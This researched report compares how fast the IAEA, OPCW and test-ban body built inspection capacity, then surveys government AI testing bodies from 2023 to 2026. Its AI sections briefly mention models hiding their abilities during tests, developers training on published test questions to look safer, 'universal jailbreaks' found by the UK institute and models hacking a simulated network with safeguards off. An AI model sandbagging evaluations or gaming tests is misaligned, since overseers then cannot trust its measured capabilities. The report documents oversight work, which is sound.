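President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Twelve countries drafted its founding treaty, the Statute, and a conference of 81 countries approved it unanimously in October 1956. The Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957, and the agency held its first General Conference in Vienna that October. *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, by David Fischer, is the fullest account of these years. Fischer was a South African diplomat who helped negotiate the Statute and then worked for the agency for 25 years, so he was well informed but hardly neutral.

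A preparatory commission of 18 countries spent the year before the conference getting the agency ready. Its staff worked past midnight seven days a week. They drafted a budget, staff rules and an agreement with the Austrian government, often by copying other UN bodies. But they wrote very little about safeguards, the accounting and inspection that the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The member states disagreed too much about what safeguards should cover.

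India and other developing countries feared that safeguards would hold back their nuclear industries. According to Fischer's *Nuclear Safeguards* (2007), the Soviet Union called safeguards a "spider's web" that would trap such countries. Six Western European countries had set up their own nuclear body, Euratom, with its own safeguards. In 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom check US-supplied nuclear fuel and equipment in those countries. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general, protested to Eisenhower by telegram. The US decision kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also removed the Soviet Union's main reason to support the agency, because IAEA inspectors would not be allowed into West Germany.

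In June 1958 India proposed that the IAEA postpone setting up a safeguards division. The Board of Governors, the agency's executive body, rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6. The next month Cole appointed Roger Smith, a Canadian physicist, as the division's director and first member.

The division still had nothing to inspect. To break the deadlock, Canada in effect donated uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and Japan asked the IAEA to safeguard it. The Board argued for several days in January 1959 before approving rules for that one reactor. The staff could not repeat this for every reactor, so in May they proposed general rules. These went through two committees and the General Conference before the Board adopted them on 31 January 1961. Fischer quotes a description of the text as "one of the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history". The rules covered only reactors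 producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, which were mostly used for research.

The rules for inspectors took another five months. The IAEA had to give at least a week's notice of a normal inspection and name the inspectors. The government could reject any of them, choose their routes and send its own officials along. In 1962 the agency carried out its first inspection, checking the design of a small research reactor in Norway.

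The IAEA held its first training course for inspectors in 1969, seven years after the visit to Norway, so a shortage of trained people does not explain the delay.

### The Soviet Union changes its position

By 1963 Canada and the United States were selling power reactors to India, and Britain was selling one to Japan. The 1961 rules did not cover reactors that large. That June the Soviet Union voted with the rest of the Board to extend the rules to reactors of any size. Its representative, Vassily Emelyanov, told his startled colleagues that his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task.

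The French representative, Bertrand Goldschmidt, attributed the change mainly to better Soviet relations with the United States after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union had also quarrelled with China after helping it towards a nuclear bomb. Fischer thinks the underlying reason was West Germany's growing nuclear programme, which the Soviet Union wanted inspected.

After that, the technical work moved quickly. In February 1964 the Board asked a working group to rewrite the whole system, and a year later the Board provisionally approved the result with no votes against. The earlier rules had taken 20 months and covered only small reactors. The Board voted unanimously to extend the new system to reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, in 1966 and to plants that make fuel in 1968.

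The agency also got more to inspect. Its agreements covered 36 reactors in 11 countries by mid-1964, and 78 reactors and four other plants in 32 countries by mid-1970. Much of this growth came from the United States' decision to require IAEA safeguards on its nuclear exports, except those to Euratom. Every affected country except Japan objected at first, because they knew the American inspectors who already visited them, whereas the IAEA might send someone from a hostile country. They accepted the requirement because they needed American fuel.

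In 1967 ten inspectors tested their methods at a reprocessing plant in New York State. They could account for more than 99.7% of the nuclear material that passed through it.

### Eight years to reach agreement with Western Europe

The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA had previously checked particular plants and shipments, so it needed new rules to track material through a country's whole nuclear industry.

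The treaty required its first members to begin negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days and finish within another 18 months. A committee open to all IAEA members held its first meeting on 12 June 1970, and 48 countries took part. It finished a model agreement of 116 paragraphs on 10 March 1971, less than nine months later. The committee could work this fast partly because the IAEA had been studying the technical problems since 1967, before the treaty opened for signature. The staff had also prepared a draft and tried it out in talks with Finland.

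West Germany and the four other Euratom members that had signed the treaty would not ratify it until they knew what inspections they would face. Euratom at first wanted to do the inspecting itself, with the IAEA only making spot checks. They eventually agreed that both would inspect, but the arrangements took eight years to complete:

| Stage | Completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the agreement, after the model text was ready | April 1973 | 2 years 1 month |
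| Ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty | May 1975 | 2 years 1 month |
| Passing laws and taking other steps to let inspectors in | February 1977 | 1 year 10 months |
| Settling the last important facility attachments | March 1979 | 2 years 1 month |

Japan insisted on terms like Euratom's, and its agreement entered into force in December 1977. The IAEA's negotiators said they had offered Euratom and Japan special terms for purely technical reasons. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction", because the real aim was to get them to ratify.

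These countries also had a practical reason to settle. Fischer explains that under the treaty, the United States could no longer legally supply fuel for reactors in West Germany, Italy or Belgium until those countries had ratified it and accepted full IAEA safeguards.

### How the OPCW trained inspectors in advance

Governments began negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980 and opened it for signature in Paris in January 1993. It was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than January 1995. Hungary became the 65th country to ratify on 31 October 1996, so the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997.

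A preparatory commission began work in The Hague in February 1993, so it had more than four years to write procedures, choose equipment and recruit inspectors. Hungary's ratification also gave it a firm date to work towards.

The first group of 146 trainees took a 20-week course, according to OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997). The course was held at 24 sites in 14 countries and included trial inspections. It ended on 31 May 1997, so it must have started in January, less than three months after Hungary ratified. The trainees could qualify this quickly because they were already specialists. Applicants for the next group, except those applying as medical staff, needed at least six years' practical experience in the chemical industry or with munitions.

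The OPCW started with 111 available inspectors, according to its *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). The first inspection began on 1 June 1997 at an American plant that was destroying chemical weapons. By the end of the year, the inspectors had completed 125 inspections in 22 countries, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). They had also met the treaty's deadline for visiting all 34 former weapons factories on their list.

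The first year was less international than these figures suggest. Inspectors spent 77% of their working days in the United States, the only member that destroyed chemical weapons that year. Russia, which had the world's largest stockpile, did not ratify the treaty until November. According to the Acronym Institute, José Bustani, the OPCW's first director general, had called Russia's ratification his "top priority" when he took office in May.

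The OPCW could not at first appoint 25 of the 146 trainees because their countries had not ratified the treaty. It hired 14 of them later in 1997, and accepted only citizens of member states for the next group. That group trained from January to May 1998, and by the end of the year the OPCW had 205 inspectors. By the end of 2002 it had carried out 1,327 inspections in 51 countries.

### What was still unready

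The OPCW's inspectors were ready before many of its member governments. Members had 30 days to declare their chemical weapons and relevant factories, but only 31 of the first 87 did so on time. At the end of 1997, 32 of the 105 members had still declared nothing.

The planners had also expected many more factories:

| Type of site | Expected | Declared by the end of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Handling chemicals that pose a significant weapons risk | 950 | 265 |
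| Making common industrial chemicals that can also serve as weapons or ingredients | 1,500 | 394 |
| Making other organic chemicals | 15,000 | 3,589 |

In each category, members declared about a quarter of the expected number. Some governments attributed the shortfall to missing declarations, while others suspected that members had overlooked sites they should have declared. The OPCW ended the year with about 40% of its budget unspent, partly because some members paid late and partly because it had too few personnel staff to hire people once the money came in. Like the OPCW's planners, those at the Building Safety Regulator had no earlier caseload to go by, but they expected too few cases.

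Other preparations were incomplete. Staff had to copy confidential declarations on paper because the secure computer system was late and had not met the recommended security standards. By December the OPCW had approved final agreements for only two of the sites it had inspected and temporary arrangements for five. Another 78 sites still needed an agreement. During 37 inspections, the host country restricted the use of equipment that the OPCW had approved.

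The inspectors also took no chemical analysis equipment on any inspection in 1997, and relied on the host country's instruments when they needed a sample analysed. The OPCW planned to use a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, which identifies chemicals in a mixture, as its main instrument. Laboratories had used such machines for decades, but the OPCW needed one that would reveal only chemicals relevant to the treaty, to protect companies' trade secrets. It was still testing a modified version at the end of 1997. The reference data for identifying chemicals covered less than a tenth of the chemicals likely to be relevant.

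Most of these problems had eased by 2003, when the OPCW could analyse samples itself or send them to approved laboratories. But ten years after the treaty opened for signature, its members had still not agreed how to protect confidential samples sent to an outside laboratory. No country had requested a challenge inspection, in which inspectors are sent to a member at short notice because another member suspects it of cheating. The OPCW had practised for one, but did not yet know whether a government under suspicion would cooperate.

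### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. It cannot take effect until all 44 listed countries with nuclear reactors ratify it. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

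The treaty's preparatory commission has nevertheless spent nearly thirty years building the monitoring system. It plans to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories around the world. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sounds in the ocean, very low-pitched sounds in the air and radioactive particles. The first stations met the commission's standards in 2000, and about 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories had done so by the mid-2020s. In October 2006, with the network still incomplete, its stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test.

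Governments could build this network because a station in one country can detect an explosion in another without that country's permission. Scientists had also started work on exchanging earthquake data between countries in 1976, twenty years before the treaty was ready.

The commission has had much less success with inspections, because it can't send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. It has held large exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan, with each host's consent, but nobody knows how long it would take to mount a real inspection in a country that wanted to hide something.

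### The milestones compared

| Milestone | IAEA | OPCW | Test-ban organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger publicly recognised | 1945 | 1915 | 1954 |
| Treaty opened for signature | October 1956 | January 1993 | September 1996 |
| Mandate in force | July 1957 | April 1997 | Not yet |
| Opening | October 1957 | May 1997 | March 1997, provisionally |
| First inspection | 1962 | June 1997 | None allowed yet |
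| Steady capacity | About 1979 | Late 1998 | Monitoring network about 90% complete |
| Proven authority | 1981 | 2021, debatable | Not yet |

The dates for public recognition are those of the bombing of Hiroshima, the first large gas attack of the First World War, and an American hydrogen bomb test whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The IAEA has had steady capacity since its settlement with Euratom, which let it inspect most of the large nuclear industries in countries without nuclear weapons. In 1981 it reported that it could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in Pakistan and another in India. Both governments later accepted extra checks, which is modest evidence of the agency's authority. In 1991 the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme showed how much the inspectors could miss. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of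 Syria's rights under the treaty because it had used chemical weapons, but this did not force Syria to comply.

Counting from the opening for signature, the OPCW took four years and five months to begin its first inspection, while the IAEA took between five and six years. The OPCW looks much faster if one counts from entry into force, because that leaves out the four years before its treaty took effect, when it did most of its preparation. It also began on a much larger scale than the IAEA, with 111 inspectors, and visited 107 sites within seven months.

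### Political and technical delay

How fast an agency moves once governments stop objecting helps show whether earlier delay was political or technical. After the Soviet Union changed its position in 1963, the IAEA needed only a year to rewrite its safeguards, which suggests that most of the earlier delay was political. Politics also caused most of the delay in the agreement with Euratom, since the model text was ready in 1971. Settling the facility attachments took real technical work, but also bargaining over what inspectors could see.

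The two kinds of delay are harder to separate for the OPCW because they overlapped. The 45-month wait for enough countries to ratify was a political delay, but even with that extra time, the OPCW's computers and analysis equipment were not ready. If 65 countries had ratified quickly, the convention could have entered into force in January 1995, and the OPCW would have had about half as long to prepare. More of its equipment and procedures would probably have been unfinished, and it might not have had trained inspectors.

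Ratification and technical preparation can happen at the same time, so whichever takes longer determines when inspections can begin. For the test-ban treaty, that is ratification, so better sensors will not make the first inspection happen sooner.

The way a treaty is drafted can also cause political delay. The negotiators of the test ban gave each of 44 countries a veto over its entry into force. The chemical weapons treaty could take effect without some of the most important countries, and it nearly took effect without the United States, which ratified it only four days earlier. A lower threshold lets a treaty take effect sooner, but its inspectors may then have no access to the countries that matter most.

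### An international agency for AI

OpenAI's Sam Altman and others have suggested the IAEA as a model for AI. The proposals vary, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), but they generally call for an agency that would set safety standards, check that developers follow them and help share the benefits of AI. Some would have it track advanced computer chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. Others would have governments confine the most dangerous research to a joint international laboratory, which would require inspectors to look for secret projects elsewhere.

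An optimistic lead time combines the fastest stages from the two inspectorates:

- from proposal to agreed treaty: 2 years 10 months (IAEA)
- from agreed treaty to entry into force: 9 months (IAEA)
- from entry into force to first inspection: 1 month (OPCW)

That adds up to three years and eight months. If governments began negotiating in January 2027, the first inspection would take place around September 2030.

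The IAEA took more than eight years to get from Eisenhower's speech to its first inspection, and the OPCW took 17 years from the start of negotiations. Some stages went quickly because work had been done beforehand or put off until later. Countries could approve and ratify the IAEA Statute quickly partly because negotiators had left the hardest arguments about safeguards for later. The OPCW could inspect within weeks of its treaty entering into force because it had spent four years preparing. An AI agency whose treaty entered into force after nine months would have only those nine months to prepare, unless governments had started during the negotiations.

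A treaty between fewer countries could be much faster. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty abolishing their medium-range missiles, and inspections began the following July. Euratom, with six members, also had safeguards running before the IAEA did. The United States and China develop most of the leading AI models, so an agreement between them would cover much of the danger, and other countries could join later. But the missile treaty followed six years of interrupted talks, and its inspectors counted large objects that both armies already kept track of.

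Supplier countries could also get inspections started sooner by making them a condition of buying advanced chips, as the United States did with nuclear fuel. This would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips, and the agency could cover the supplier's own models only if the supplier accepted inspections too. The countries with nuclear weapons largely avoided inspections in the IAEA's early years, which caused lasting resentment among the others.

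The technical work could take longer for AI than it did for nuclear material or chemicals. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the plant's records, but counting the chips in a data centre doesn't show what they have been computing. Seismic stations can detect nuclear tests from a distance. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but no remote sensor can tell whether it is training a dangerous model. To find out, inspectors would probably need access to records or software that companies guard closely. They would also need tools that could confirm that a company had followed the rules without revealing how its models work. The OPCW had a similar problem with trade secrets and had not solved it after four years, even though it was adapting an ordinary laboratory instrument.

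Governments could start developing such tools before they agree on a treaty, as earthquake scientists did for the test ban. The existing network of national AI testing bodies could do some of this work without a ratified treaty. Governments could also practise inspections on volunteers. The IAEA did this in the early 1960s, when the United States offered it four reactors to test its procedures on.

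Wasil points out that the IAEA was founded after the atomic bombings had made the danger obvious, while experts still disagree about whether and how AI might cause a global catastrophe. More agreement would help, but the IAEA's history suggests it would not be enough, since governments that knew what had happened at Hiroshima still spent years arguing about who could inspect a small research reactor.

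The agency would also depend on powerful countries to enforce its findings. The IAEA and the OPCW can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can block action there. Wasil gives the example of Russia protecting Syria. The United States and China also have vetoes, so neither would have to fear Security Council sanctions if inspectors caught it breaking an AI treaty. Each would have to rely on the threat of pulling out to deter the other from cheating, as the United States pulled out of the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018.

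A disaster might persuade governments to hurry. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered new inspections, and the IAEA carried out its first within six weeks, with the right to go almost anywhere. But the agency had already been inspecting nuclear sites for nearly thirty years, and Iraq was in no position to refuse. After an AI disaster, a government might also accept inspectors, but there would be no trained international inspectorate to send.

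## Government AI testing bodies, 2023 to 2026

The IAEA carried out its first inspection about five years after its founding. Britain's AI testing body began testing frontier models in November 2023, the month the government founded it. Three years later it could measure how well an unreleased model breaks into a company's network, but it still had no power to block the model's release.

### What a testing body needs

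To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, a government needs researchers, computing power, access to the model and methods for testing it. It also has to get the results to somebody who can act on them.

Testers need more access than the public gets. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, so a tester who uses the public version may learn only that these safeguards work. According to slides from NIST (2026), the parent of the US testing body, developers agree to let American testers use models before and after release, and they waive the terms of service that would forbid attacks on the safeguards.

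*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, describes how the British institute combines several methods to test models. Automated tests use hundreds of questions to assess a model's abilities quickly. Specialists in a particular threat, such as biological weapons, then try to get dangerous help from it. In "uplift" studies, volunteers such as computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with the model's help, and researchers measure how much difference the model makes.

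Scores can be misleading. According to the think tank IFP, a model may get an answer by trying every possibility, or fail because the question contains a mistake, so testers have to read hundreds of pages of its working. A model may also hide its abilities during a test. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) says the institute has been trying out ways to detect this.

IFP estimated that the American body would need $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, or $26 million for a basic version. By IFP's formula, only about $6 million of the larger sum would go on computing and most of the rest on staff, at about $350,000 each including overheads.

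### The British institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models, with an initial £100 million. That November, at the first international AI Safety Summit, ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. It was part of an existing government department and did not need an Act of Parliament. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates its first evaluations to November 2023.

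Companies gave the institute access voluntarily. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it had let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. By November 2024 the institute had tested 16 models, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by December 2025 it had tested more than 30. In May 2026 it had about 100 staff, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

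The institute tells developers about these gaps, and they try to fix them. Beaumont writes that the institute, working with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological weapons safeguards, found dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", which get round a model's safeguards on a wide range of subjects. The institute never certifies a model as safe, and it keeps some results secret because they could help an attacker.

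In February 2025 ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary told Parliament that the new name better described the institute's existing work, which did not focus on free speech or bias.

The institute's legal position has changed much less than its size. In late 2024 the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, which Ilott and Leung, who then ran it, called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. But the government's 2026 legislative programme contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Ministers have been readier to provide money, and in October 2026 they announced an extra £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, 2026, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*).

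### A test that models beat on first use

In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A security firm helped to build it, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

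OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, the 23 successful runs cost roughly $7,000, so nearly all the expense was in building the test.

These results do not show what an ordinary user could do, because the institute tested the models with their hacking safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The test still clearly separated the two new models from the older one, and the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they found their own ways in without human help.

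Success rates on Zero Energy also stopped distinguishing between the strongest models almost at once, though the institute can still compare how long the models take. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive. IFP budgeted on the assumption that most tests will last for years, so staff who build them can move on to running them. The institute will probably have to keep building new hacking tests, at least, and $84 million may be too low an estimate for a body that does this in every field.

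The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released it in mid-November, and the institute published its results on 1 December. OpenAI had already rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level on its own scale, and the institute's results supported that rating. The decision to release the model with safeguards was OpenAI's to make, and it may have been the right one.

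The institute's warnings reach the top of the British government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on AI. In late November the institute warned that there was no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems. Burnham called for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

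### The American body

The US government announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Taylor (2026), who helped to set up the institute, writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that its mandate came from an executive order written for much weaker models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. That November, the US and British institutes published their first joint test, of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

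In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus more on national security and foreign models. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISSI's technical work continued after its first change of name. Its researchers built a copy of Google's office software to test whether attackers can hijack AI agents, and used AI models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which covered the models' security flaws.

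In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST also became CAISI's acting director, Axios' *Scoop* reported. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its test reports.

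In November the Associated Press found that CAISI still had no permanent head and was still publishing no findings. Two former officials said in the story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that CAISI staff had instructions to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften the findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

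CAISSI receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer says the British budget is almost six times CAISSI's, but counts a federal loan that raises CAISSI's funding to about $15 million. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff, which would mean CAISSI has about 30 people.

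More of the British institute's findings are also public. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISSI found, though CAISSI may have reported problems privately. CAISSI's staff include some of the best technical people in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who once led work on making OpenAI's models behave as intended.

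### The American testing framework of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models before release. CAISSI already did such tests, and in March it was chairing a government taskforce on AI testing that included the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. But the order gave those two agencies and the Treasury the job of developing a classified test of models' hacking ability. Senator Ted Budd (2026) described the order in a letter to the White House.

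If a model scores above a secret threshold, the NSA's director can designate it a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access to it for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily.

The NSA's director helps to set the threshold and decides which models cross it. Mingyan Liu objects to this in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), because no outside expert could catch a mistake. She proposes that government-funded research centres check the tests and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The extra check would take time, but these centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff.

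Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its results where possible so that other researchers could use them. Taylor wants CAISI to publish some of its tests alongside the classified ones. Critics say published tests would show adversaries what to evade, and Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are also public. The comparison is weak, because publishing a good encryption method does not make it easier to break, whereas developers can train a model on published test questions and make it look safer than it is.

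The government soon showed that it could block a powerful company without using the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline. But Transformer reports that presidential advisers and cabinet members fought over the decision, and that the test results had little influence on it.

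In September Trump asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. By November the administration had not said how it would check whether they were.

### Raising the budget towards $100 million

Several proposals would give CAISSI more money. The president's 2027 budget request includes $27 million for CAISSI, about what IFP thinks a basic version would need. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISSI into law and authorise $20 million a year.

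Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks CAISSI will eventually need close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). FedScoop reports that he proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISSI would need. Transformer's sources say House spending rules kept the figure at $20 million.

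More money would let CAISSI hire staff and help it build tests as elaborate as Zero Energy, but neither the government nor the companies would have to act on the results. A separate draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan comes closer to regulation. It would move CAISSI out of NIST and have it license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors, but could ignore its advice.

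Writing CAISSI into law would at least make it harder to dismantle. In a few months of 2026, the administration removed one director, lost another and stopped the publication of test reports, all without needing a vote in Congress.

### The EU AI Office and the international network

The EU AI Office has strong powers but few testers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission, which the office is part of, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, about a third as many as the whole British institute. The office has sent its first requests for information, but these don't show whether it can handle a dispute with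 a large developer.

By November 2024 ten governments, counting the EU as one, had testing bodies or similar organisations in an international network. Japan's institute opened in February 2024. Singapore gave the role to an existing university research centre. Members compare methods and run some joint tests, which could eventually help an international inspectorate. In 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

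### Private evaluators inside the companies

Taylor thinks the American founders' main mistake was leaving testing outside the companies. He compares AI with chip manufacturing, where a final test shows only that a chip has failed, while measurements at each step show where the process went wrong. He writes that the founders needed teams working alongside the developers but had neither the money nor the access to place them there.

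In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a private non-profit evaluator, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other private evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

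Anthropic likens the METR staff to the examiners whom governments station inside large banks. They can also be compared to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, but those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a plant to shut down. METR can only publish what it finds, and no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to continue the arrangement if they dislike the reports.

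Even so, an evaluator present during training may notice a problem months before a government team gets a few days with the finished model. METR's staff also have more independence than the Boeing engineers who checked their own employer's aircraft. But the arrangement covers only companies that agree to it, and private evaluators generally lack the classified knowledge that governments use to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon.

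Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the frontier developers. It would test models that companies volunteer up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this would leave the companies in charge of measuring themselves.

### The AI bodies beside the older institutions

| Institution | Danger recognised | Mandate | Opening | First decision | Steady capacity | Proven authority |
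|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | 2023, no statute | 2023 | By May 2024 | Not yet | Not yet |
| CAISSI | 2023 | 2023, no statute | Early 2024 | November 2024 | Not yet | Not yet |
| EU AI Office | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 | None known | Not yet | Not yet |
| Building Safety Regulator | 2017 | 2022 | 2021 | 2021 | Not yet | By 2025 |
| US aviation | By 1919 | 1926 | 1926 | 1926 | Unclear | 1931 |
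| US drug review | 1937 | 1938 | 1938 | 1938 | 1990s | By 1962 |
| US reactor licensing | 1945 | 1954 | 1954 | 1956 | Early 1960s, lost by 1970 | 1979 |
| IAEA | 1945 | 1957 | 1957 | 1962 | About 1979 | 1981 |
| OPCW | 1915 | 1997 | 1997 | 1997 | Late 1998 | 2021, debatable |

For the British and American testing bodies, we count the first test report they published as the first decision. The danger date is 2023, the year of the first AI Safety Summit, where governments agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

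Britain and the United States reached the early milestones quickly because they did not wait for legislation. They put the new bodies inside existing departments and hired or borrowed people who already understood AI. Companies gave these bodies access voluntarily, so nobody had to negotiate access rights, which the IAEA had to do. Their test reports are not binding, so neither country needed an agreed pass mark or an appeals procedure before starting.

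It is harder to tell when a testing body has reached steady capacity, because no law specifies which models the British institute must test or how quickly, so it cannot officially fall behind. The FDA's shortage of reviewers was similarly hard to see when drugs went on sale by default after 60 days. One sign of limited capacity is that by early December the institute had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expected to test other companies' models later. Its staff also have to replace tests as models become too capable for them, so a larger share of them work on preparation than at a regulator whose methods last for decades.

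Authority takes longer to establish because a testing body must first be given the power to refuse. Britain and the United States have not given theirs that power. The EU's AI Office has had it only since August 2026 and has not yet used it against a determined opponent.

### Whether AI disproves long lead times

Britain went from announcing a taskforce to testing models in about seven months, and had one of the world's leading AI testing bodies within three years. Companies have fixed flaws that the body found without being legally ordered to. An optimist could conclude that the decades nuclear and drug regulators needed are a poor guide to AI, and that a small expert body that companies trust may do more good than a licensing office.

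That is a fair argument about testing, but four of the six older institutions in the table also completed their first decision in the year they opened, including the American aviation regulator, which had hardly any staff. Older institutions usually took years to handle their normal caseload on time, and the AI bodies have not done that yet. The optimist is comparing the AI bodies' early progress with the full timelines of the older institutions.

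The voluntary fixes are good evidence that companies will cooperate when a repair is cheap and improves their product, but they provide little evidence of what would happen if the British institute thought a model should not go on sale at all. In the United States, where the government forced a company to withdraw models, the decision was political and the testers played only a minor part.

Testing without the power to refuse approval more plausibly covers only the early stages of building a regulator. That early work can still save years, as Britain's voluntary licensing authority for embryo research did for its statutory successor. The AI Security Institute could give an AI regulator a similar start by providing people who already know how to test models and have worked with the companies.

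Voluntary testing could also become a reason to delay legislation. British ministers have given the institute more money while rejecting compulsory testing before release, and they can point to its successes when asked for a regulator. If Parliament created one, the institute's staff could start testing for it almost immediately. But someone would still have to set the score on a test like Zero Energy above which the regulator must refuse a model, and be ready to defend that limit in court against the model's developer.

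## Losing technical capacity and rebuilding it: the Office of Technology Assessment

Britain and the United States set up their AI testing bodies within months, but a government can lose technical capacity just as fast. In 1995 the US Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had advised it on science and technology for more than twenty years. No dedicated team took over the work until 2019.

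### What OTA did

In the 1960s, members of Congress had to judge government projects largely on the advice of the agencies that wanted to run them. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. Representative Emilio Daddario introduced a bill on technology assessment in 1967, and in October 1972 Congress passed a law based on the idea.

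The Technology Assessment Act required OTA to give Congress early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. OTA could not regulate anything or run laboratories. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. Only the board, the director or a committee chair could start a study, according to the Congressional Research Service's (CRS) *The Office of Technology Assessment*. CRS, which answers members' research questions, is well informed but has a stake in the subject, because some politicians wanted it to take over OTA's work.

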